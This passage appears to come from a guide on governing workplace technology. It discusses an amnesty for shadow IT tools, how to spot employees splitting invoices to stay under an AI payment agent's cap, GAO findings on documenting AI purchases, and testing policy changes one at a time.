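Punishing everyone on the lists would lead employees to hide their tools better. Chris Pesola, CIO of the engineering company Roush, argued in IBM's press release that the goal is visibility and partnership rather than eliminating shadow IT. A short amnesty that lets employees register tools without penalty would fit that aim. The CIO still has to block a tool that sends customer data to an unknown vendor.

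People also work around approved systems. If the agent pays 90 invoices a month between $3,800 and $4,000, but the clerks receive only 15 between $4,000 and $4,200, somebody is probably splitting or trimming invoices to stay below the cap. The head of accounts should ask why before tightening the rule. If the gate takes nine days and small suppliers need their money in five, a faster gate may solve the problem. If one buyer is responsible for most of the invoices, the company may have a fraud to investigate.

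The company should write down what it learns. According to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*, GAO found that federal agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Officials at four agencies said their policies didn't require it. Officials told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. For the invoice policy, a short entry for each change would be enough, with the reason, the expected effect and a date for checking whether that effect occurred.

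Changes are easier to judge one at a time. If the company speeds up the gate, raises the cap and installs a new model in the same month, it won't know which change affected the error rate. It could instead try the faster gate on a randomly chosen half of its suppliers for three months, then compare the number of invoices just below the cap in each half.
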